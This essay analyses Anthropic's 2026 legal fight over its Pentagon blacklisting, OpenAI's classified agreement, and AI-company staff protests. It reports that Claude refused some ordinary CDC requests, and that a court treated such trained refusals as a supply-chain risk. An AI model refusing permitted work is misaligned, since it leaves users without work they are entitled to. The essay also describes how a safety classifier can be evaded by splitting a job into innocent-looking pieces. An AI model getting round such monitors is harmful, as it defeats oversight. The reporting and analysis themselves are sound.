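The claim about interference during an operation did not hold up in the lawsuit. Anthropic submitted evidence that it has no access to a model after handing it over, and the government did not rebut this. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, alter a deployed model, or shut one down. To change Claude's behavior, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk,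 but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. Wei and Shu listed updates and suspension of access among a supplier's means of control, but Anthropic had neither once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems.

The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it. This is possible in principle, and tests might miss the change, because nobody can fully inspect how a large model works. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model of its kind, and said the difference was that it no longer trusted Anthropic. At a hearing in May, its lawyer Sharon Swingle cited a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

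The Pentagon also had a practical reason to do more than end its own contract with Anthropic. Claude had reached classified networks as part of other companies' products, so ending the direct contract would not have removed it. Lin answered that the ordinary purchasing rules seem to deal with unwanted subcontractors, and that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum.

### Anthropic's case

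Amodei argued on technical grounds that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. In a January 15 email, he told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how "these particular models behave", including how they fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise in running operations. Manufacturers ordinarily tell buyers about conditions under which they know a product will fail, and buyers ordinarily want that information.

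Anthropic argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". An analyst could always buy commercial data about Americans, but no agency had the staff to combine and read it all. A model can do that, and it may collect more about Americans than the user intended.

The argument about weapons could stop applying as models improve, and the Pentagon might reasonably ask why its own testers shouldn't decide when that has happened. The surveillance problem, by contrast, gets worse as models improve. The Pentagon's natural reply is that Congress should set limits on surveillance, and that a company shouldn't write them into a contract. It would certainly be better for Congress to set them. But Anthropic was refusing to sell a service, which is much less than legislating, and the Pentagon could buy the service from another company. Amodei repeatedly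 offered to help it switch.

Enforcement was a bigger weakness in Anthropic's position. The company could not see how the military used Claude, so it would probably not have known if someone had crossed a red line in the contract. Contract language can still matter, since a military lawyer can cite it and an officer can point to it when refusing an order. But this protection is modest and falls well short of the "operational veto" that Michael described.

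### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had invoked two laws, and challenges to decisions under them go to different courts. A 2010 law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems because of a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Under the other law, from 2018, the risk can come from "any person" and includes the risk that this person may "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use, as the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Only that court can review a decision under the 2018 law, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one in Washington and one in Lin's court in San Francisco.

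The judges had little precedent. Lawfare, a legal publication, identified only one earlier public use of either law. Its analysis conceded that the Pentagon had some real concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier but argued that the designation exceeded what the law authorizes.

The difference in wording helps the government under the 2018 law, because "any person" covers everyone, while an American company that argues openly about a contract is hard to describe as an adversary. Training a product to refuse certain tasks also arguably counts as manipulating it. But both definitions include "sabotage" and "maliciously", which suggests that Congress was thinking of covert harm both times.

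#### The ruling for Anthropic

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors, and the designation under the 2010 law. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers by lawful means. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

The most important finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a matter of public concern, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government could then avoid liability by proving that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

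Much of the evidence of motive came from officials' own statements. Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The government's records contain no mention of a supply chain risk until after the dispute became public, and Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei publicly refused.

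The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. It pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the measures came only after it rejected the clause. This argument is serious, since the refusal and the publicity came together and their effects are hard to separate. Lin answered that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without alarming anyone. Lin also noted that the government now feared tampering whatever the contract said, and inferred that accepting the clause would not have saved Anthropic. That inference is doubtful, because Hegseth's ultimatum had offered to spare the company if it accepted.

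The breadth of the measures is better evidence of punishment. Fear of sabotage in military systems does not explain why the federal housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor could not use it for unrelated civilian work. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

Lin also found that the designation did not satisfy the 2010 law, which she read as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth was supposed to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not be enough, but the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees did not discuss any. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the designation and learned their factual basis only after it sued.

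#### The rulings for the Pentagon

In the Washington case, by contrast, three D.C. Circuit judges refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they considered the case. They acknowledged that it raised "novel and difficult questions", as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports, but they decided the request by comparing the harm to each side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against a court managing how the military obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

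At the hearing on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that even without the officials' rhetoric and their fear of a remote kill switch, the Pentagon would still have a concern because "the model is unpredictable". Anthropic's lawyer replied that a customer who distrusts a product can stop buying it. Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026) in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on June 3. Anthropic challenged that decision too.

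On September 25 the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 law covers. He reasoned that Anthropic admits it trains Claude not to do certain things, that this training had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the argument over an overseas military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. He described the danger as "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

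On the constitutional claims, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company rejected an essential contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. The 2018 law allows the secretary to postpone notice when national security urgently requires it. The urgency is debatable, because the Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude and was still negotiating with Anthropic. But the Pentagon could have had good reason to stop any new use of Claude at once, in the first week of a war.

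#### Why the judges disagreed

Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban and a boycott that nobody would defend in court, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the designation under the 2018 law, which keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain. A judge could consistently reject the broad measures and uphold the narrow one.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit's majority also had different dangers in mind. Lin looked for a reason to think that Anthropic would secretly damage its product and found none. The majority considered it enough that Claude might refuse to do something the military needed. The best-documented refusal in Lin's order involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025. Claude refused some prompts about the agency's work, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin saw this as a customer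 complaint that had been resolved, but refusals of this kind supported the majority's conclusion that Claude's training could obstruct the government.

The majority's approach affects every AI supplier, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. If a disclosed refusal can count as a supply chain risk, a supplier's safety measures can be grounds for excluding it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that the ruling widens the legal meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. In the ruling's defense, judges have left these decisions to the secretary, who may well choose to tolerate sensible refusals, but suppliers would have to rely on the secretary's goodwill.

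Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse, the judges disagreed about whether Anthropic fits the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary power over all contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive".

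The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive. The government was likely to appeal Lin's August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). For now, civilian agencies may use Claude, but the Pentagon has excluded it from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them.

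### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

During the court cases, the Pentagon was replacing Claude on its classified networks, which the agreements of May 1 had opened to eight other companies. On September 10, Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the work on Palantir's systems, including Maven, had moved off Claude months earlier, and that he expected to finish the rest by the end of the month. The Pentagon later confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

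The process took about seven months, roughly one more than the March order had allowed. During that time, which included part of a war, the Pentagon kept using a product it had officially called a security risk. It presumably had no adequate substitute at first, which supports Michael's view that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

It is unclear how much performance the military lost. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but he had a strong incentive to say so. Another official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the government portal, which did not allow users to build agents or connect the model to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

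The speed of the change affects the companies' bargaining power more than small differences in quality do. In February Anthropic's position was about as strong as an AI supplier could hope for, because its model was already embedded in the main targeting system and its rivals were not yet on the classified networks. Anthropic still did not win an exception, and a company that refuses the clause now would start from a weaker position.

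### What the refusal cost

Anthropic was prepared to lose the Pentagon as a customer, as its offers to help with the transition show. Hegseth's order that defense contractors stop all business with the company was a much larger threat, since many of its commercial customers also sell to the military. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Lin's rulings lifted the order against contractors and the government-wide ban. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to get such rulings, or been able to afford two lawsuits at once.

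Some of the effect may outlast the order. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. No court requires that, but a contractor who depends on the Pentagon may prefer not to test which uses are allowed.

The break between Anthropic and the government was never complete. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and briefed several agencies on it. Lin cites press reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, began using it. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together. Mythos was evidently useful enough that parts of the government dealt with Anthropic despite the official policy.

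In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). It is not clear that this later clash had anything to do with Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI, which had signed with the Pentagon, also limited the release of a new model at the government's request, so the order may reflect a general tightening of control over powerful models.

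Hegseth issued the ultimatum before the war began, so the war did not cause it. The war most clearly affected the remedy. In April the D.C. Circuit cited the war as a reason not to suspend the designation, and by the time Lin issued a final ruling in August, the Pentagon had moved much of its work to other suppliers. Even a complete victory for Anthropic on rehearing would not bring that business back. A company that holds to a red line in wartime therefore has to expect to suffer most of the harm before any court decides whether the government acted lawfully.

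The case counts against the leverage prediction. Anthropic insisted on limits it justified partly by its own testing, and it lost the work. The Pentagon showed that it valued control over the model's use more than Anthropic's judgment about where the model would fail.

What the case implies for the muting prediction depends on why the government punished Anthropic. If the Pentagon did so only because the company rejected a contract clause, as the D.C. Circuit's majority held, a supplier can accept the clause and still campaign for safety laws. If Lin is right that Anthropic's public criticism provoked the punishment, a cautious supplier will keep its disagreements private. Amodei told staff in a leaked memo that the company's support for AI regulation was among the reasons for its treatment, but neither court found that. Other companies don't know which account is right either, so their safest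 course is to accept the clause and say little.

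## OpenAI's classified agreement and the role it gave safety staff

OpenAI accepted the all-lawful-uses clause on February 27, 2026, hours after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, but claimed to have protected its red lines by other means. The next day, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said it would keep running the model's safeguards itself, with its own safety researchers involved. If this is accurate, OpenAI's safety staff have roughly the power that the leverage prediction requires, and the Pentagon granted it just before the Iran war.

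OpenAI said it had stayed out of classified work before this agreement because its safeguards were not ready. The blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that OpenAI negotiated the agreement in about three days, from Wednesday to Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that the company should not have rushed.

### The safeguards OpenAI described

OpenAI has three red lines, on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. To uphold them, it relies on where the model runs, the safety stack, its own staff and the contract.

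The model runs only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, presumably because the weapon has to keep working when it loses its connection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that the agreement restricts deployment to "cloud networks", so the limit is apparently contractual.

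The cloud-only limit protects less than it seems to. In *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026), an unnamed source points out that much of the work before a strike, such as identifying and tracking targets, happens in the cloud. A cloud-only model could therefore still help choose what a drone attacks. The limit also does nothing to prevent mass surveillance, which involves so much data that an agency would run it in the cloud regardless. It does help in that every request has to pass through servers where OpenAI can place its safeguards.

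Those safeguards, called the safety stack, include classifiers, which are smaller models that monitor the main model and can block its output. If an analyst asked for a profile of everyone who attended a protest in Chicago, the model might refuse, and if it didn't, a classifier might detect the request and block the answer. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers and use them to verify independently that nobody has crossed a red line.

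A block of this kind prevents the harm without anyone having to go to court. But the classifier has to detect the forbidden use from the input it receives. An analyst can split a large job into small, innocent-looking pieces, and a request to match two lists of coordinates looks much the same whether the coordinates belong to foreign soldiers or American commuters.

OpenAI promised engineers with security clearances who would help the government use the system, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". People with clearances can look at real military use and notice what a classifier has missed. In debates about autonomous weapons, however, a human "in the loop" usually must approve an action before it happens. OpenAI said that its researchers would "help improve systems over time", which is useful, but it did not say that they could approve or veto anything.

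Altman was blunter with his own staff, telling them at a company meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions", according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026). He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical advice but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea.

### What the contract allows

The weakest safeguard is the one OpenAI quoted at length. The published paragraph on military use starts by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) go through the qualifications that follow clause by clause and show that they add little. Use must be consistent with "applicable law", which repeats "lawful". It must also be consistent with "operational requirements", which are whatever the Pentagon needs, and with "well-established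 safety and oversight protocols", which the Pentagon could largely write itself.

OpenAI's red line on weapons has no conditions, but the contract applies it only in some cases. The system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so this clause doesn't prohibit such use where no rule requires human control. Likewise, the limit on high-stakes decisions covers only those that already need a human's approval.

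On both subjects, the Pentagon agreed to follow rules it already had to follow, which is a much smaller promise than the red lines suggest. The agreement still adds some protection, because an officer who broke a Pentagon directive would also be breaking the contract, and OpenAI says it could terminate the contract for a violation.

One sentence in the published text bears on the leverage prediction. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires AI in such systems to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld think the sentence describes existing policy and creates no new duty. A court might disagree, since the parties presumably included it for a reason. Under either reading, the sentence gives OpenAI's safety staff no role in the testing.

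### An example: purchased data about Americans

The military can buy data about Americans from brokers, including where their phones have been, what they browse and what they buy. According to thezvi, the Pentagon's insistence on analyzing such data finally ended its talks with Anthropic. In a test case that thezvi quotes from Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, someone asks the model who went to a certain mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York. To answer, the model has to combine the location and travel records of many Americans, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

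Under the February wording, the first question is whether the query is lawful. It probably counts as a lawful purpose, because the government treats buying and analyzing such data as legal. Laperruque (2026) notes in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that the government has never publicly explained how this complies with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and that no independent court has ruled on it.

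The February text also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". But records that are openly for sale are arguably not private, and Axios' *Scoop* reported that this wording would have left location, browsing and financial data from brokers "up for grabs". A single query with a stated purpose is hardly "unconstrained" either. The remaining obstacle is a reference to Pentagon directives that require a foreign intelligence purpose, but an analyst looking for a foreign agent's contacts could meet that requirement.

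OpenAI's staff did not accept this reading. Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, said publicly that the agreement already prohibited the analysis of bulk data on Americans. When asked where, he replied that OpenAI and the Pentagon shared this interpretation, an assurance that lasts only as long as neither side changes its mind.

Altman then asked the Pentagon's Emil Michael to rework the text, and on March 2 OpenAI published two additional clauses. The first prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by buying or using commercially acquired personal information.

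On an ordinary reading, the amended agreement forbids the Tulsa query, which uses purchased personal information to find out where particular people in the United States have been. Carson thought that the new language, if both sides applied it in good faith, added a limit missing from current law, which lets intelligence agencies analyze such data freely.

Carson then imagined how an "evil" Pentagon general counsel would get around the clause. It cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which defines surveillance roughly as intercepting communications, so the lawyer could argue that buying records isn't surveillance. The lawyer could also argue that a one-off query is neither "tracking" nor "monitoring", because both words imply following someone over time. Laperruque adds that the government has argued for years that surveillance happens when an agency collects data, not when it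 searches data it already has.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate", which the digital rights group EFF would call "weasel words", leave more room for surveillance of Americans. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if only one percent of those users were American, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, warns that unless the contract defines surveillance to include such foreseeable results, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition".

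The critics are right that the wording is ambiguous, but the ambiguity matters more in some cases than in others. A government lawyer would struggle to call the Tulsa query incidental, because it starts from a place in Oklahoma. A search of the prayer-app data for a foreign suspect's contacts is much easier to defend, even if it turns up thousands of Americans. The March wording probably stops the crudest uses and lets the Pentagon decide first about the rest.

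OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had agreed to exclude its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, from the deal unless they signed a new agreement. Those agencies make heavy use of purchased data, so Laperruque considers the exclusion meaningful. But he asks whether it would hold in a joint task force, or if an agency had another part of the Pentagon run a query for it. The two clauses OpenAI published do not cover either situation. When OpenAI published them, sources told Axios that the parties had not yet formally signed them.

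### Whether a later change in the law would matter

OpenAI said that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", and that use must therefore stay within current standards even if the government later relaxes them. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

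Howard and Versweyveld argue that a court would not read it that way. Courts normally take a reference to the law to mean the law in force when somebody acts. Parties who want the law as it stood at signing to apply include a "freezing clause", and OpenAI published none. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks' contracts required them to obey all applicable statutes, and the Supreme Court understood this to include statutes that Congress passed later.

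Some of their other precedents fit less well. In one, the Supreme Court refused to enforce a couple's lifetime railroad passes after Congress had prohibited free travel. That case shows that a contract can't authorize what a new law forbids. The worry about OpenAI's agreement is that a new law or policy might allow more than the old one did, and the Pentagon could still legally keep a promise to do less. The published text doesn't explicitly freeze the old rules, and Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce such a freeze against the government even if it did.

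The best evidence for OpenAI's interpretation is that the contract cites the weapons directive by its date, January 25, 2023. This gives the company an argument about weapons testing, but it has no similar argument about surveillance, because the years attached to the surveillance statutes are just part of their names. The Pentagon can also loosen its own policies without Congress, "whenever it wants", according to Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI.

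### The documents released in September 2026

For six months the public had only the excerpts that OpenAI chose to publish. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language in March, OpenAI's spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier statements. The Intercept later obtained papers through its lawsuit, including the February 27 amendment, which extends OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement to classified networks.

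Under that amendment, OpenAI places engineers inside the military to help government employees set up and use the system. They "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations. This confirms part of OpenAI's announcement, but the released text does not mention the safety researchers who were to be in the loop with the engineers.

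Such researchers might appear in the "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted in full. The released Google and xAI papers have no such section, but The Intercept reported that the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may have one.

The request for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates" comes from an earlier version of the contract, numbered P00003, which lists testing and refining these models among OpenAI's deliverables. Both sides signed a separate document on February 6 that records OpenAI's agreement to P00003. If the text released under that number is the one OpenAI signed, then OpenAI accepted the wording on refusals.

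Nate Evans, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'" and that the document "appears to be an earlier draft proposed by the Department". He said the Pentagon agreed to remove the wording before the parties signed.

The Intercept reported that the government changed its account several times. The Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed version. Within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said that the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the government would supply the correct one, but gave no definite date.

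Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael at the Pentagon, was not sure what the document was but suggested it might be a draft. Tiedeman promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, later said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Taken literally, this covers only contracts in force when Bliss spoke, while Evans's denial covers every contract OpenAI has ever signed.

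OpenAI's version is plausible, because negotiators exchange drafts and a records office can easily pull the wrong file. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. The correct version of P00003 would settle the matter. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all of its text.

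Even on OpenAI's account, the draft conflicts with something the company said in March. Defending the deal on LinkedIn, Mulligan wrote that the Pentagon "was not asking us to modify how our models behave" and that its position was "build the model however you want, refuse whatever requests you want". If Evans is right, the Pentagon had recently asked for models that seldom refuse. It may have dropped the idea by the end of February, but OpenAI had good reason to know that the Pentagon cared how its models behaved.

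### Technical control and contract terms

Mulligan mainly argued that critics had focused on the wrong safeguard. She wrote that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway", and OpenAI's contract gives it control over the models and the safety stack it deploys. Her argument has considerable merit, because a classifier that blocks a forbidden request protects better than a contractual ban that the supplier cannot monitor, such as the one Anthropic wanted.

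Contract remedies are also slow and uncertain. Tillipman explains that a supplier in a dispute under an ordinary government contract usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards. A prototype agreement falls outside the law that governs such disputes, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. In March Tillipman could not tell which kind of contract OpenAI had. The released papers show that it amends the 2025 prototype agreement, but not what remedies it contains. Any termination would come after the misuse had happened.

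But Tillipman also identifies the weak point in OpenAI's argument. The published text does not settle who prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. The Pentagon can cite its right to use the system for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI can cite its control of the stack. In his January strategy, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and Tillipman reads this as aimed at technical refusals as well as contract terms.

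Altman's remarks to staff suggested that OpenAI had no firm contractual right to keep its safety stack. He said he hoped the company's models would be good enough for the government to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. On this account, the Pentagon accepts the safety stack because it values the models, so the stack becomes less secure as rival models improve.

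OpenAI wrote that other labs had weakened their technical guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. thezvi correctly objects that Anthropic already had trained refusals, classifiers and engineers working with the military. But Anthropic could not see its monitor's scores or change a deployed model. If OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers on classified networks, it has more control than Anthropic had.

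This makes the Pentagon's behavior puzzling. It called Anthropic a security threat partly because the company might interfere with a model during an operation, but OpenAI would be better placed to do that. Tillipman suggests that the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of a supplier disabling the system mid-operation. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to control the safeguards at all times. OpenAI's control may be narrower than it described. Or officials may have objected less to refusals than to a company claiming authority to decide what the military may do, which is how Mulligan described their position.

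EFF rejects the whole approach because "technical assurances have never been enough to rein in surveillance agencies". That goes too far if it means such controls are useless, since a block that works for only a year still prevents misuse during that year. But EFF is right that they cannot replace enforceable limits. OpenAI can run its classifiers only while the Pentagon allows it, and the contract determines how easily the Pentagon can withdraw that permission. The most valuable clause in the agreement would be one that protects the safety stack from the Pentagon. OpenAI has described such a clause but has not published it.

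### What safety staff gained

OpenAI said publicly that it would not deploy without safety guardrails, that it had "full discretion" over them, and that researchers with security clearances would be involved. Its safety researchers can quote this to an executive who wants to back down from these commitments. OpenAI also expects to join a Pentagon working group on new AI capabilities and privacy with other AI companies and cloud providers, where technical staff may be able to raise concerns.

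The rejected wording on refusals could be the affair's best evidence for the leverage prediction. If Evans's account is accurate, the Pentagon asked for weaker safeguards, OpenAI said no, and it kept the contract and won a larger one three weeks later. Nobody has said who inside OpenAI objected. It may have been the safety staff, or lawyers worried about bad press.

The March amendment gives less support to the leverage prediction, which is that pressure for safeguards will come from the military buyer. Tillipman attributes the amendment, which gave OpenAI better terms, to public backlash, including a user boycott and letters from employees, and not to any formal legal or governance review. The military buyer agreed to the change while insisting that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

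The Pentagon does test what it buys. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon made a separate OpenAI product available for unclassified work on August 31, 2026, after months of security testing. A requirement that can delay a launch for months gives influence to the people who can satisfy it. For security testing, those people are likely to be the engineers who protect data and networks, and only sometimes the researchers who study whether a model behaves dangerously.

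Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's safety stack has ever blocked a military request, or what the Pentagon did if so. They don't know how many safety researchers have clearances, what those researchers can see, or whether any of them can stop a deployment without an executive's consent. Public spending records will not help, because Poulson points out that prototype agreements are exempt from disclosure on the government's main spending website. OpenAI's published account of the agreement omits the clause on the safety stack and the number of cleared researchers, though the company could publish both without revealing anything about an operation.

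## Staff protest at Google in 2018 and across the companies in 2026

Employees of AI companies have no formal say over military contracts, but in 2018 Google's staff made the company give one up. Google staff tried to stop another in 2026 and failed. OpenAI strengthened its Pentagon agreement in March 2026 after customers and some of its own employees objected.

### Project Maven

In Project Maven, the Pentagon used AI to analyze drone footage, partly to find targets. In 2018 roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's Maven contract, and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signers wanted Google to leave the project and promise never to build technology for warfare. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 80,000 employees at the start of that year, so about one in twenty signed.

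Google's management first defended the contract, then decided not to renew it. The company then published AI principles that ruled out weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. Later that year, Google dropped a bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract because of these principles, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an essay by a former safety researcher at the company's AI laboratory.

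The protesters got less than they had asked for. Google's principles still allowed much military work, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. But the protesters did change what Google would sell, and the ban on weapons work lasted more than six years, until the company removed it in February 2025.

Management also made a second protest harder to organize. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan that Google closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). Still, 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter in May 2024 urging the company to drop its military contracts. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* puts that at about 5 percent of the laboratory's staff, the same share as in the Maven petition.

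### The letters and the court brief of early 2026

The first protests of 2026 were about Anthropic's contract. In late February, while Anthropic was under Hegseth's ultimatum, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight", as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The plan depended on every supplier refusing, so that the Pentagon would have nobody to switch to. OpenAI signed its classified agreement on February 27.

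By the next day, 573 people at Google and 93 at OpenAI had signed the letter, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Alphabet had grown to about 190,000 employees, so Google's signers were about 0.3 percent of the workforce. OpenAI had a few thousand, so its share was several times larger.

Turner guessed that Google could ignore a hundred ordinary engineers quitting, but not ten whom it could hardly replace, and perhaps not even one. He therefore tried to put pressure on the company through Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

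About 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed Turner's petition to Dean within a day or two. According to The Decoder, the petition demanded no surveillance of American citizens with Gemini and no autonomous weapons without human oversight. Judging by GZERO's figures, DeepMind had about 4,000 employees in 2024, so the share of people building the models who signed may be similar to the share of all Google employees who signed the Maven petition. Turner later regretted asking for protection only for Americans, because he had conceded part of what he wanted before any negotiation.

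On March 9, Dean and other researchers from Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. They signed in a personal capacity (Fortune, 2026). According to Turner, who recruited 8 of the 18 signers from DeepMind, they argued that as experts they considered Anthropic's technical and policy concerns legitimate, even though they worked for its competitors. Turner also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief on Google's behalf. Microsoft filed its own brief, but Google did not.

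On March 18 the *New York Times*, in a passage that Turner quotes, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned a contract in 2018. The signatures on the employees' brief added to their fear that it might back out again. The 2018 protest was still making Google a less attractive supplier, and Turner reasonably claims some credit for reminding officials of it. But their hesitation lasted less than six weeks. It may even have hurt the protesters' cause, because a supplier known for staff revolts has to offer more reassurance, though nobody has reported that this affected the terms.

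### Google's agreement for classified use

On Monday, April 27, more than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, sent a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They asked Google to refuse all classified work, no longer just to set red lines, and called this the "only way to guarantee that Google does not become associated with such harms". Turner signed, although he thought this was the wrong place to draw the line. The demand was broad, but staff could check whether Google met it, whereas they could never have seen whether the military was respecting a red line on a classified network.

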